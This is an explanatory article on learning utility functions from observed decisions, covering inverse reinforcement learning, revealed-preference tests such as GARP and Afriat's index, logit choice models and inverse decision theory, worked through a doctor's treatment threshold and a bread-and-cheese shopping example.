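# Learning a Utility Function from Observed Human Decisions, and What Regularisation Does to the Result

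## What it means to learn a utility function from decisions

Learning a utility function from decisions means inferring how much people value different outcomes from the choices they make between them. Economists have used such estimates to forecast how many commuters would take a railway that had not yet opened, and Google has used them to recommend driving routes. The main obstacle is that many different utility functions lead to the same choices.

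Consider a doctor whose patient may have a disease. There is no further test to order. The doctor thinks the disease is present with probability p, and she must either treat now or wait. That makes four possible outcomes, since the patient has the disease or does not, and gets the treatment or does not. A utility function gives each outcome a number, so that an ideal decision-maker picks the option with the highest expected number. Here is one that the doctor might have, with figures chosen only for illustration:

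| | Patient has the disease | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 70 | 90 |
| Wait | 20 | 100 |

On these numbers, treating a healthy patient costs 10 points in side effects, and leaving a sick patient untreated costs 50. The doctor does not know which column her patient is in, so she weights each column by its probability. The weighted sum is the option's expected utility, which Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, write in this form for the treatment decision:

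expected utility of treating = p × U(treated, sick) + (1 − p) × U(treated, healthy)

expected utility of waiting = p × U(untreated, sick) + (1 − p) × U(untreated, healthy)

At p = 0.3, treating scores 84 and waiting scores 76, so a doctor who maximises expected utility treats. At p = 0.1, treating scores 88 and waiting scores 92, so she waits. The treatment threshold lies between these two probabilities. Pauker and Kassirer (1980) derived a threshold of this kind in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*. The probability p is the doctor's belief that the patient is sick, and her choice depends on that belief even if it differs from the share of such patients who turn out to be sick.

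Many illnesses take more than one decision. A patient who comes back every month presents the doctor with a sequence of them, and what she does at one visit affects what she faces at the next. The usual formal description is the Markov decision process, which Rawat and Rust (2026) set out in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and machine-learning researchers infer preferences. It consists of states (the patient's condition at a visit), actions (treat or wait), the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a reward function, which gives the utility of a single step. A discount factor β, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Total utility is the discounted sum of the rewards,

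r₀ + βr₁ + β²r₂ + …

so with β = 0.9 a reward of 10 that arrives six visits from now adds about 5.3 to the total. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists also use the word for taxes and regulations.) The ideal decision-maker follows the policy with the highest expected total.

### The forward problem and the inverse problem

Going from utilities and beliefs to choices is the forward problem. Solving it can take a great deal of computing, but it has a definite answer. In a Markov decision process, the best expected total that anyone can get starting from state s, written V(s), satisfies Bellman's equation:

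V(s) = max over actions a of [ r(s, a) + β × Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ]

The sum runs over the possible next states s′. The best action has the highest immediate reward plus discounted future value. Rawat and Rust explain that when there are finitely many states and β is below 1, exactly one V solves this equation and, apart from ties, it determines a single best action in every state.

The inverse problem is to infer utilities from choices, and the same choices can fit more than one set of utilities. Suppose an observer sees the doctor treat one patient at p = 0.3 and leave another untreated at p = 0.1. The table above is consistent with both choices. So is a table in which untreated disease has a utility of 40 instead of 20. Under that table, treating still has the higher expected utility at 0.3 (84 to 82), and waiting still does at 0.1 (94 to 88). At p = 0.2, however, treating is better under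 the first table (86 to 84) and waiting is better under the second (88 to 86). Seeing the doctor's choice for such a patient would rule out one of the tables, provided she maximises expected utility.

No amount of watching gets rid of the utility function that is zero everywhere. If every outcome is worth zero, treating and waiting both have an expected utility of zero at every p. Both are then optimal, and so is anything the doctor could ever do. A program whose only instruction is to find utilities under which the observed choices are optimal can return all zeros and be formally correct. (Doubling every number in the table, or adding 100 to each, also leaves the choices as they were, but that ambiguity is harmless here: the doctor's trade-offs stay the same.)

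Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, treat this degeneracy as a key issue. They first describe all the reward functions under which a given policy is optimal, then look for the one that separates the observed policy as far as possible from inferior ones. The zero function scores poorly because it makes all policies equally good. They call their criteria heuristics, which seems right. Preferring a wide gap is reasonable, but the doctor's records don't imply that her true utilities have one.

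### Data, a decision model and a rule for choosing

Every method for the inverse problem needs data on decisions, a decision model, and a rule for choosing among the utility functions that fit. For the doctor, the data are records of what she knew about each patient, what she could have done and what she did.

The decision model is the assumed rule that turns utilities and beliefs into choices. The simplest rule is to maximise expected utility exactly, but real doctors do not follow it closely. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that thresholds calculated this way have typically looked implausibly far from those doctors act on. This may be because people often violate expected utility theory, but Djulbegovic and colleagues also suspect that analysts have applied the model to cases it does not fit.

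An analyst who distrusts the model still has to assume something about how the person decides. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021) point out in *Inverse Decision Modeling* that behaviour supports no useful inference otherwise. If the doctor might be picking the worse option every time, her records fit the exact reverse of the utilities they seemed to support. Jarrett and colleagues say most earlier work assumed an ideal or nearly ideal decision-maker and inferred only the utility function. Their framework lets the analyst fix some parameters of the decision model and learn others from behaviour, including biased beliefs and limits on how flexibly someone can act. This broader task is called inverse decision modelling, and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the part that infers a reward function from sequences of observed actions.

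The analyst needs a rule for choosing between utilities that the data and the decision model both allow, such as 20 and 40 for untreated disease. "Regularisation" can mean one such rule, a penalty on large, irregular or implausible utilities. It can also mean a cost or noise term inside the decision model, which is a claim about the person whose choices the analyst is studying.

### Where the idea came from

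In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed basing the theory of consumer behaviour on purchases instead of on any measure of satisfaction. A shopper who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the first. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences among gambles meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. Those preferences also determine the utility function, apart from its zero point and its unit.

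This result is compatible with the previous pages, where the doctor's choices fixed very little, because the theorem assumes more information than an observer has. It starts from a person's preferences between all possible gambles, including which ones she is indifferent between. An observer has only a finite list of choices, and cannot tell from a choice whether the person would have minded the alternative. The zero function, which amounts to total indifference, therefore fits any list of choices.

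Control engineers came to the problem through control laws, which are rules for steering a machine. They normally derive a control law from a performance index, a formula that scores how well the machine is doing. Kalman (1964), in *When Is a Linear Control System Optimal?*, posed the reverse problem of finding all the performance indices for which a given control law is optimal. Obermayer and Muckler (1965), in *On the Inverse Optimal Control Problem in Manual Control Systems*, a report for NASA, applied this problem to human operators. They did so partly because nobody knew how to write down the index, and engineers were trying one after another until the resulting behaviour looked good.

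Obermayer and Muckler also encountered the degeneracy that Ng and Russell would describe 35 years later. They noted that any control system, even an unstable one, is optimal under a suitable loss function. Following Kalman, they restricted the problem severely, to linear systems with a single control variable and quadratic loss functions, among other conditions. Under those restrictions, some control laws are not optimal for any permitted loss function, so the claim that an operator is "optimal" can be false. However, the true loss function may lie outside the permitted class. They described their own data on human operators as inconclusive, although some trends were consistent with optimising behaviour.

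Daniel McFadden's work on discrete choice, meaning choice among a finite set of alternatives, gave economists a practical way to estimate utilities from survey data. *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2000) describes his model, in which a person's utility for an alternative is the sum of two parts. The first is common to everyone with the same observed attributes, such as age and income. The second varies between people in ways the analyst cannot see. Each person picks the alternative with the highest total, but the choices look random to the analyst.

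Earlier psychological models, by Thurstone and Luce, had treated choice itself as random. Their interpretation and McFadden's can lead to the same formulas, but they explain the doctor's decisions differently. If she treats one patient and not another with identical records, McFadden's interpretation is that she noticed something the records leave out, while the psychologists' is that she might have decided differently about the same patient.

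The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed inverse reinforcement learning in 1998. One use he suggested was building computational models of human and animal behaviour, which are hard to specify by hand, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018). By then, economists such as Rust had extended McFadden's approach to sequences of decisions. Rawat and Rust find that the two fields began independently but came to use similar mathematics, including the same formula for the probability of each choice.

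### Predicting, understanding and acting for someone

People estimate utilities to predict choices, to understand the person who makes them, or to act on that person's behalf. The purpose determines how accurate the estimate must be.

A utility function can predict well even when parts of it are wrong. In the early 1970s, McFadden's team surveyed commuters in the San Francisco area before the BART rail system opened, and forecast that it would carry 6.3 percent of work trips. The official forecast was about 15 percent, and the actual figure in 1975 was 6.2 percent. Yet McFadden later wrote in Access Magazine that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons". It had overestimated how willing people were to walk to public transport, and how many would keep using buses once BART was running. Someone deciding where to put station car parks would have needed those estimates to be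 right.

The case for estimating utilities is strongest when circumstances change, because otherwise a forecaster could just extrapolate past behaviour. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could hardly show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Gillingham and colleagues that estimated what Danish consumers want from cars and then simulated other tax rates. The simulations suggested that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on petrol would make most citizens better off, increase revenue from cars and cut carbon dioxide emissions. Such a forecast relies on the estimated preferences staying accurate at prices nobody in the data has faced.

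Understanding someone requires a better estimate than predicting their choices does, because the utilities are what we want to learn. The two tables for the doctor predict the same choices at p = 0.1 and p = 0.3, but the first puts the benefit of treating a sick patient at 50 points and the second at 30. Both put the harm of treating a healthy patient at 10 points. A hospital ordering drugs could use either table if few patients have p between 0.1 and 0.3, but a researcher studying how much this doctor fears a missed diagnosis would get a different answer from each.

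A wrong guess about what someone is trying to do can also make competence look like error. Obermayer and Muckler recount a 1960 study by Leonard, who checked whether human operators came close to the smallest possible average squared tracking error. They mostly did, except in aileron control in a simulated F-80 aircraft. The operators had deliberately kept loose control of the ailerons and concentrated on pitch, so they looked poor at their task when judged on the ailerons alone.

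*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Abbeel and Ng, gives an algorithm that learns a task from an expert's demonstrations. It performs nearly as well as the expert on that task, judged by the expert's own unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function. A reward function that is good enough for one task can still fail at another. Amin, Jiang and Singh study this problem with an agent that acts for a human in one task after another and receives a demonstration each time it surprises the human by acting suboptimally. They measure success by how few surprises there are.

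The largest published application Rawat and Rust know of is of this kind. Google Maps estimated a reward function with 360 million parameters from 110 million trips, and its recommended routes improved by 16 to 24 percent on a measure of route quality.

When several utility functions fit equally well, the purpose can affect which one to choose. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) show in *On the Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that, depending on the application, some reward functions perform better than an arbitrary pick from those compatible with the evidence. They also show that the better choice does not have to be compatible with the evidence.

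## Recording the decisions and checking that they are consistent

A hospital's files show which patients a doctor gave a drug, but to infer what she values, an analyst also has to know what else she could have done. For example, if she sent patients home untreated in a week when the pharmacy had run out of the drug, the analyst can't use those decisions to infer how much she worries about side effects.

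A usable record therefore holds the option she took, the ones she turned down, what she knew at the time and what happened to the patient. What she knew is usually the hardest part to get. The files contain the test results, but she also saw the patient, and her probability p reflects both. Unless somebody asked her for p on the day, the analyst has to reconstruct it.

### Decisions and outcomes

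Suppose the doctor sees 100 patients for whom she puts p at 0.1. She waits with all of them, which has the higher expected utility under her table (92 against 88). About ten turn out to have the disease. An analyst who assumes she chose each outcome that occurred will count ten choices of an untreated sick patient (worth 20 to her) over a treated one (worth 70), and will wrongly conclude that she prefers to leave sick patients untreated.

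But "sick and untreated" was never one of her options. Each time, she chose a gamble with a 9 in 10 chance of 100 and a 1 in 10 chance of 20, and ten times it came out badly. The analyst has mistaken her bad luck for a preference. To learn her utilities, he has to judge each decision by what she believed when she made it.

Outcomes are still useful for estimating the probabilities she faced. If ten of 100 similar patients had the disease, 0.1 is a sensible estimate of the risk. An analyst who does not know her beliefs will often use this estimate instead. This assumes that her beliefs match the true frequencies, an assumption economists call rational expectations. If she overestimates the risk, the analyst will infer that she is more afraid of a missed diagnosis than she is.

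The frequencies can also be hard to estimate. When the drug works, a treated patient ends up well whether or not he had the disease, so his outcome does not show whether he had it. The informative outcomes come mostly from patients the doctor left untreated because they looked healthy to her. An analyst who cannot see everything she saw will underestimate the risk of disease among the patients she treated.

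### Does any utility function fit?

Before estimating anything, the analyst can check whether any utility function could have produced the choices. Suppose the doctor treats a patient at p = 0.1, waits at 0.2 and treats at 0.3. The difference in expected utility between treating and waiting is a straight line in p, and no straight line is positive at 0.1, negative at 0.2 and positive again at 0.3. The only utility tables that allow all three choices make treating and waiting equally good at every p. Unless she is indifferent in this way, either she is not maximising expected utility with a fixed table, or the recorded probabilities are not the ones she had in mind.

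Economists developed the general version of this check for shopping, where prices and a budget determine exactly which options the buyer turned down. For example, a buyer might choose one loaf of bread and two cheeses when bread costs 1 and cheese costs 2, but two loaves and one cheese when the prices are swapped. Economists write these choices as bundle (1, 2) at prices (1, 2) and bundle (2, 1) at prices (2, 1).

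| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prices (1, 2) | 5 | 4 | (1, 2) |
| Prices (2, 1) | 4 | 5 | (2, 1) |

On the first occasion, she could have bought (2, 1) and had 1 left over, enough for another loaf. If more is better, her choice of (1, 2) implies that she strictly prefers it to (2, 1). By the same reasoning, her other purchase implies that she strictly prefers (2, 1) to (1, 2), so no utility function that rises with quantity can explain both purchases.

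The generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP) rules out such cycles at any length. Write x R y if the buyer took bundle x when y cost no more, and x P y if she took x when y cost strictly less. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state the axiom as the requirement that no sequence of chosen bundles satisfies

x₁ R x₂ R … R x_K, and x_K P x₁

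It is easy to see that a buyer who maximises an increasing utility function obeys this. The economist Sydney Afriat proved the surprising converse in 1967. If a finite list of purchases satisfies GARP, then some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function makes every one of them optimal. (A function is concave if a blend of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their utilities.)

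The proof turns the axiom into a set of inequalities that a computer can check quickly. The purchases pass if there is a utility level u for each one, and a positive number m for the value of extra money at that purchase, such that for every pair of purchases s and t

u_s ≤ u_t + m_t × (cost of bundle s at prices t − amount spent at t)

For the bread and cheese, the bracket is 4 − 5 = −1 both times, so the conditions become u₂ ≤ u₁ − m₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − m₂. Adding them gives 0 ≤ −m₁ − m₂, which is impossible when both m's are positive.

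Now change the purchases, so that she buys (3, 1) at prices (1, 2) and (1, 3) at prices (2, 1). Each bundle costs 5 when the other would have cost 7, so there is no cycle. Setting both u's to 0 and both m's to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the construction that Dziewulski and colleagues use then gives a utility function for b loaves and c cheeses:

U(b, c) = the smaller of b + 2c − 5 and 2b + c − 5

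Both purchases are optimal under this function, which values (3, 1) and (1, 3) equally. But the inequalities also hold when u₂ is 1, which ranks (1, 3) higher, and when u₂ is −1, which ranks it lower. So the purchases pass the test but don't show which of the two bundles she prefers.

The theorem has to assume that more is better, because otherwise a constant utility function fits every possible set of purchases, just as the zero function fits anything the doctor does. Assuming concavity as well rules out no further data, because if any increasing utility function fits, a continuous and concave one does too, as Dziewulski and colleagues point out. They also note that a perfectly rational buyer can fail GARP if every good comes only in whole units, but not if she can spend her leftover money on a divisible good.

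### How far from consistent

With enough purchases, almost everyone breaks the axiom somewhere, so economists usually measure by how much. The most common measure is Afriat's efficiency index. For a number e between 0 and 1, economists treat the buyer as having preferred her bundle to another only if the other would have cost at most e times what she spent. Lowering e first discards the comparisons in which the other bundle would have cost nearly as much as she spent. The index is the highest e at which no cycle remains.

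In the example, the buyer spent 5 each time, when the other bundle cost 4. For any e above 0.8, 4 is less than 5e, so both preferences are still strict and still form a cycle. At e = 0.8, 5e equals 4, so neither preference is strict, the axiom holds, and her index is 0.8.

Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, interpret this number as a measure of waste. If the buyer likes (1, 2) at least as much as (2, 1), then at prices (2, 1) she paid 5 when 4 would have made her at least as well off. If she likes (2, 1) more, she overpaid at the other prices. So whatever her utilities are, she wasted 20 percent of what she paid in at least one purchase.

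In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv, Müller and Silverman tested almost 1,200 Dutch adults online. In each of 25 rounds, a participant divided a budget between two accounts at different prices. The computer then picked either account with equal probability and paid out what was in it. The average consistency index was about 0.88, so a typical participant wasted around 12 percent of the budget in at least one round. Scores varied a good deal, and people who scored one standard deviation higher had 15 to 19 percent more household wealth, although this correlation doesn't establish that consistency made them richer.

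*Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes an experiment in which Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budget problems about risk, time, sharing with others, and food. The model's average index was above 0.997 in all four areas, higher than human subjects achieved in comparable experiments. However, the test cannot distinguish carefully considered choices from choices made by a simple rule. A program that always spends half its budget on each good scores a perfect 1, because there is a utility function for which that rule is optimal.

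The score also depends on how demanding the budgets are. A buyer who picked a random point on each of the two budget lines in the bread-and-cheese example would break the axiom only one time in nine, because only a third of the points on each line are also affordable at the other prices, and a violation occurs only when both choices fall in that third. Andrews notes that Chen and colleagues used two goods and relatively few budgets, which was enough for their purposes, and suggests that richer problems would be a harder test. Such problems are easy to generate when the subject is a language model.

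Andrews proposes using 1 minus the index as a penalty when training AI models. This would push a model towards choices that fit some utility function, without favouring any particular one. By contrast, an analyst uses penalties on utilities to choose among the functions that fit. Andrews acknowledges that a model could score perfectly on the index even if its choices fit a utility function that ranks terrible outcomes highly.

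The index depends only on the worst cycle in the data, so one careless purchase can greatly lower the score of an otherwise consistent record. It can also equal 1 when GARP fails, if some alternative cost exactly as much as the bundle the buyer took. Andrews proves that drawing prices at random avoids such ties if the buyer always spends the whole budget and decides each purchase separately.

Money-pump indices handle ties well. They measure how much money a trader could in principle extract from the inconsistency. Here, a trader could buy two loaves and a cheese for 4 at the first prices and sell them to our buyer for 5 at the second. The trader could then buy the other bundle for 4 at the second prices and sell it to her for 5 at the first, making 2 in total on her spending of 10. The drawback, according to Andrews, is that these indices can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

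Afriat's index works by shrinking budgets towards zero, so it relies on the assumption that more is better. It doesn't suit people who don't always want more, such as someone with a favourite temperature, who is worse off on either side of it. *Concave Rationalization with an Ideal Point* (2024) therefore uses an index from Houtman and Maks, which is the largest share of choices that a single utility function can explain. For the bread and cheese, that share is one half.

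### Testing beliefs and utilities together

The shopping test assumes that the buyer knows what she is getting. The doctor does not know what the outcome will be, and neither does a gambler, so their choices depend on their beliefs as well as their utilities. Andrews describes a test by the economists Echenique and Saito for whether some combination of fixed beliefs and a concave utility function for money could explain a set of bets. The analyst can run it without knowing the true frequencies of the outcomes, and so can drop the assumption that beliefs match them.

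Suppose one ticket pays 1 if it rains tomorrow and another pays 1 if it stays dry. With 5 to spend at prices (1, 2), a gambler buys one rain ticket and two dry tickets. Another day, with 9 to spend at prices (2, 1), she buys four rain tickets and one dry ticket. Her choices satisfy GARP, because the second bundle would have cost 6 at the first prices, when she had only 5 to spend.

Yet between the two days the rain ticket went from half the price of the dry ticket to twice the price, and she moved towards rain. If her beliefs stay fixed and extra money matters less the more she has, she cannot do this. Echenique and Saito's condition picks it up by multiplying price ratios. For two bets, if she holds more rain tickets on day 2 and more dry tickets on day 1, it requires

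(rain price on day 2 ÷ rain price on day 1) × (dry price on day 1 ÷ dry price on day 2) ≤ 1

Here the product is 2 × 2 = 4, so she fails. The full condition applies the same idea to longer lists of comparisons.

But she may have seen a weather forecast in between. If so, her beliefs changed for a good reason, and the consistency check failed because the record left out what she knew.

### When the record holds only purchases

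Shop data usually consist of prices and quantities, often for only part of what someone buys. A supermarket knows what a customer spent on food but not how much she could have spent. Polisson and Quah argue that the test still makes sense here if the analyst asks whether each basket was the cheapest way to reach the level of satisfaction it gave her, rather than whether she got the most from a budget. She has a reason to be thrifty with food, since it leaves more money for everything else. GARP characterises both kinds of behaviour.

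This version lets the buyer choose when to consume more. In an example from Polisson and Quah, a shopper buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and later (2, 2) at prices (2, 2), spending 10 in all. Had she bought the larger basket first and the smaller one later, she would have spent 8. Under GARP this is not a mistake, since the second purchase might have been for a festival. An analyst who knew there was no festival might reasonably disagree, but he could not learn that from the purchase data alone.

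Once purchases pass the test, or nearly pass it, the analyst can try to estimate a utility function from them. *Uncovering Utility Functions from Observed Outcomes* (2025) presents an algorithm for this, PEARL (Preference Extraction and Reward Learning), which combines revealed-preference theory with inverse reinforcement learning. The "outcomes" in the title are purchases, which count as decisions here. PEARL takes the bundle, the prices and the buyer's income for each purchase, checks the purchases against GARP, and searches a family of utility functions specified by the analyst for the one that best explains them.

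One such family is the input-concave neural network, whose output is guaranteed to be concave in the quantities of the goods. Usually, each layer adds up the previous layer's outputs with non-negative weights and then applies a concave, non-decreasing function. Both steps preserve concavity, so the network is concave whatever weights it learns. It can still represent complicated relationships between goods, such as people buying less butter when bread gets more expensive.

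All the evidence for PEARL comes from synthetic data, on which it reportedly beats the benchmark both with and without noise. Simulated shoppers may be easier to explain than real ones, because whoever writes the simulation decides how the shoppers choose and what kind of noise to add.

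## Estimating utilities from single decisions

Suppose first that the doctor never makes a mistake, so that she always picks the option with the higher expected utility. An analyst can then cut her table from four numbers to two. She cannot change whether her patient is sick, so adding the same amount to both entries in a column never affects her choice. Taking 70 off the first column of the original table and 100 off the second gives

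| | Patient has the disease | Patient is healthy |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | 0 | −10 |
| Wait | −50 | 0 |

Both correct decisions now have a utility of 0. Write −c for the utility of needless treatment and −L for that of a missed disease, so that c is 10 and L is 50 here. Treating has an expected utility of −(1 − p)c, and waiting has −pL. The doctor treats when pL is greater than (1 − p)c, which rearranges to

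p > c / (c + L)

The right-hand side is the treatment threshold. For this table, it is 10/60, or about 0.17. It would be 0.5 for a doctor who thought the two mistakes equally bad.

The smaller table no longer shows that a sick patient who got treatment was 30 points worse off than a healthy patient who didn't. We can't infer that difference from any record of treatment decisions, because the doctor never chooses whether her patient is sick. A hospital therefore couldn't use her choices to decide how much to spend on preventing the disease.

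Now suppose the analyst doesn't know c or L, but sees the doctor treat a patient at p = 0.25 and wait with another at p = 0.15. Treating at 0.25 means that 0.25L is at least 0.75c, so L is at least 3c. Waiting at 0.15 means that 0.15L is at most 0.85c, so L is at most about 5.7c. The analyst can therefore infer that the doctor considers a missed disease between 3 and about 5.7 times as bad as needless treatment.

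### Each choice is a linear inequality

The same reasoning works with any number of outcomes. If someone picks option a when she could have had option b, then

Σ [P(o | a) − P(o | b)] × U(o) ≥ 0

where the sum runs over the outcomes o. The analyst knows the probabilities, so the inequality is linear in the unknown utilities. Each choice cuts away half of the space of possible utility functions. The part that survives all the cuts is convex, meaning that the average of two utility functions that fit the choices also fits them. A computer can find a point in it quickly by linear programming, although the zero function always survives too.

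Chajewska, Koller and Ormoneit (2001), in *Learning an Agent's Utility Function by Observing Behavior*, applied this idea to decision trees, which are diagrams that branch at every choice and every chance event. Hansen, Lok and Poulsen (2005) build on their method in *Learning Utility Functions by Imputing*, a student report from Aalborg University. They describe the method as marking out a feasible region in which the utilities must lie. They assume that the observer knows the probabilities the agent uses, and that the agent isn't running a similar algorithm on the observer, since each could then keep predicting the other's predictions forever.

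To get from a feasible region to a prediction of the doctor's next decision, the analyst can treat her utilities as random variables. He starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over the utilities she might have. He then discards the utilities that violate an inequality and rescales the probabilities of the rest so that they total 1. For example, he might start by assuming that L/c is equally likely to be anything from 1 to 10. After the two decisions, it is equally likely to be anything from 3 to 5.7. At p = 0.2, she treats if L is more than 4c, so the probability that she treats is now about 62 percent.

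But he might just as reasonably have assumed at the start that every threshold between 0 and 1 was equally likely. Her threshold would then be equally likely to lie anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, and the probability that she treats at 0.2 would be 50 percent. Both priors are "uniform", but they give different forecasts. With so few observed choices, it is better to base the prior on evidence, such as the utilities of other doctors.

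### When the choices conflict

Suppose the doctor also treats a patient at p = 0.1. This requires L to be at least 9c, but her decision to wait at p = 0.15 requires L to be at most 5.7c. Both conditions hold only if c and L are zero.

Nielsen and Jensen (2004), in *Learning a decision makers utility function from (possibly) inconsistent behavior*, treat inconsistent choices as random deviations from a true utility function. They present two algorithms, one that learns from a batch of observations at once and one that keeps adapting, which suits people whose preferences change over time. They report that both converge towards the true utility function with very few observations, but an experimenter can check this only where the true function is already known, as in a simulation.

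Suppose the doctor treats at p = 0.2 in January and waits at p = 0.2 in June. The analyst could average the two decisions if he attributes the difference to noise, or discard January's if he attributes it to a change of mind. He can't tell from these two decisions alone which explanation is right.

Economists usually handle conflicting decisions by adding randomness to the decision model. This is more realistic, and it avoids a technical problem that *Probabilistic models of behavior* describes. A model without noise assigns zero probability to any suboptimal choice, so one mistake among thousands of decisions rules out utilities that explain all the others.

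### Deriving the logit rule

In a random-utility model such as McFadden's, the doctor picks the option j with the highest V_j + ε_j, where V_j is the option's expected utility and ε_j is everything else that affects her choice.

The analyst doesn't see the ε's, so he has to assume something about how they vary. The convenient assumption is that they are independent of each other and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve:

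P(ε_j ≤ x) = exp(−exp(−x/σ))

The noise scale σ sets how random the choices are. To find the probability of each choice, it helps to turn the contest into a race. Give each option a finishing time

T_j = exp(−(V_j + ε_j)/σ)

The option with the highest total value has the shortest time, so whichever option finishes first is the one that the doctor picks. Substituting the Gumbel formula gives

P(T_j > t) = exp(−t × exp(V_j/σ))

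This is the formula for how long it takes an atom to decay when it decays at a constant rate, and the rate here is exp(V_j/σ). When several such events compete, the chance that a particular one happens first is its own rate divided by the sum of all the rates. So

P(choose j) = exp(V_j/σ) / Σ exp(V_k/σ)

where the sum runs over all the options k. This is the logit choice rule. With only two options, it becomes

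P(treat) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[pL − (1 − p)c]/σ))

If c is 10, L is 50 and σ is 5, the doctor treats 45 percent of patients at p = 0.15, 73 percent at p = 0.25 and more than 99.9 percent at p = 0.9. She is least consistent near the threshold, where a mistake does the least harm.

Assuming that the ε's are independent can make the predicted probabilities wrong. Suppose the doctor is equally likely to treat or wait, and the pharmacy starts to stock a second brand of the same drug. The logit rule now gives each of the three options a probability of one third, so the chance of treatment rises from a half to two thirds. In reality, whatever inclines her towards one brand also inclines her towards the other, so their ε's are correlated. Probit models allow for such correlations by using normal distributions instead of Gumbel ones, but they have no comparably simple formula for the choice probabilities.

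### Fitting the model

To estimate c and L, the analyst looks for the values that make the observed decisions most probable. For patient i, let y_i be 1 if the doctor treated and 0 if she waited, and let

d_i = [p_i L − (1 − p_i)c] / σ

The log-likelihood, which is the logarithm of the probability of all her decisions together, is

Σ [ y_i d_i − log(1 + exp(d_i)) ]

Doubling c, L and σ leaves this unchanged, so the decisions can only determine c and L as multiples of σ.

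For a fixed σ, each d_i is linear in c and L, so the log-likelihood is concave and a search can't get stuck at a local maximum below the highest one. There is exactly one maximum if no values of c and L, other than both being zero, make all her choices optimal (counting ties as optimal). A unique estimate therefore requires the kind of conflict between choices that made the inequalities fail. If her choices are perfectly consistent, the analyst can usually keep improving the fit by multiplying c and L by ever larger numbers, and there is no finite estimate.

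Suppose she sees ten patients at p = 0.1 and treats two of them, then sees ten at p = 0.3 and treats eight. No utilities except zero satisfy all the inequalities. The logit model can still match both frequencies exactly, with d = log(2/8) = −1.39 at p = 0.1 and d = log(8/2) = 1.39 at p = 0.3. Solving for the two unknowns gives c = 2.77σ and L = 11.09σ, so L is 4c and the threshold is 0.2.

But with only twenty patients, the standard error of the threshold is about 0.04 by the usual approximation, so L could plausibly be anything from 2.6 to 7.3 times c.

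The concavity of the log-likelihood also depends on the expected utilities being linear in the unknowns. If the analyst estimates how the doctor distorts probabilities as well as how she values outcomes, the log-likelihood can have several peaks.

### Inverse decision theory

Sometimes the analyst has a decision rule to study, such as a medical guideline, instead of a list of choices. It is hard to say what losses medical guidelines are meant to minimise, especially when that involves putting a price on health. *Inverse decision theory*, by Swartz, Cox and colleagues, takes a decision rule and a model of the probabilities and finds all the losses for which the rule is optimal. The paper applies this method to cervical cancer screening.

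The stated aim of *Using Inverse Decision Theory to Determine a C/B Ratio for Screening*, a conference abstract by the same group, was to bound the relative costs and losses. Doctors could use these bounds to compare treatment strategies. *Inverse decision theory with applications to screening and diagnosis*, by Davies, Cox and colleagues, used data on whether each woman had the disease, the result of her Pap smear (a test of cells from the cervix) and the result of a colposcopy (an examination of the cervix under magnification). Some women had come for routine screening, and others had been referred after a positive smear.

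Suppose a woman who tests positive has a 30 percent chance of disease, and one who tests negative has a 2 percent chance. Treating only those who test positive is optimal if the treatment threshold is between 0.02 and 0.3, which means that a missed disease is between 2.3 and 49 times as bad as needless treatment. Recording more patients wouldn't narrow this wide range, because every patient has one of the same two probabilities. The bounds describe the values of whoever wrote the rule only if the rule was optimal for them.

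In *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, Laidlaw and Russell (2021) worked out how many decisions are needed to estimate a decision-maker's preferences precisely. The decision-maker chooses between two options to minimise her expected loss. The loss parameter in the paper is the threshold c/(c + L), so learning her preferences means finding the probability at which she switches from waiting to treating.

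Suppose the analyst wants the threshold to within ε. Consider two windows of width ε, one just above the true threshold and one just below it. If the chance that a patient's probability falls in each window is at least kε, where k measures how densely patients cluster there, then any threshold that fits all the decisions is within ε of the truth with probability at least 1 − δ, so long as the number of decisions is at least

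log(2/δ) / (kε)

A patient in the upper window gets treatment and one in the lower window does not, so an analyst who has seen one of each knows the threshold to within ε. The chance of seeing nobody in a given window among m patients is at most (1 − kε)^m, which is less than exp(−kεm). With two windows, the chance of failure is at most 2 exp(−kεm). Setting this bound equal to δ gives the formula.

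If patients' probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, k is 1, and 185 decisions are enough to find the threshold to within 0.02 with 95 percent confidence. If the probabilities are a tenth as dense near the threshold, it takes 1,845 decisions. Halving the error takes twice as many decisions, whereas with noisy choices it would typically take four times as many. Laidlaw and Russell also prove that no other method can do better by more than a constant factor.

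Laidlaw and Russell conclude that uncertainty makes preferences easier to learn. Researchers who had tried to infer rewards from people with incomplete information had expected it to make the problem harder. If the doctor had a perfect test, she would treat the sick and leave the healthy alone whatever positive values c and L had, so her decisions would not reveal those values. Laidlaw and Russell's own example is a traveller who might carry a dangerous disease. Nobody would quarantine him after a perfectly accurate negative test, but if he has a few symptoms and no test result, the decision depends on how one weighs public health against personal freedom.

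The theorem requires a particular kind of uncertainty, however. If every patient had p = 0.5, each diagnosis would be as uncertain as possible, but a doctor with a threshold of 0.17 would treat every patient, and the analyst would learn only that her threshold was below 0.5. He needs patients whose probabilities lie close to her threshold, and he doesn't know in advance where that is.

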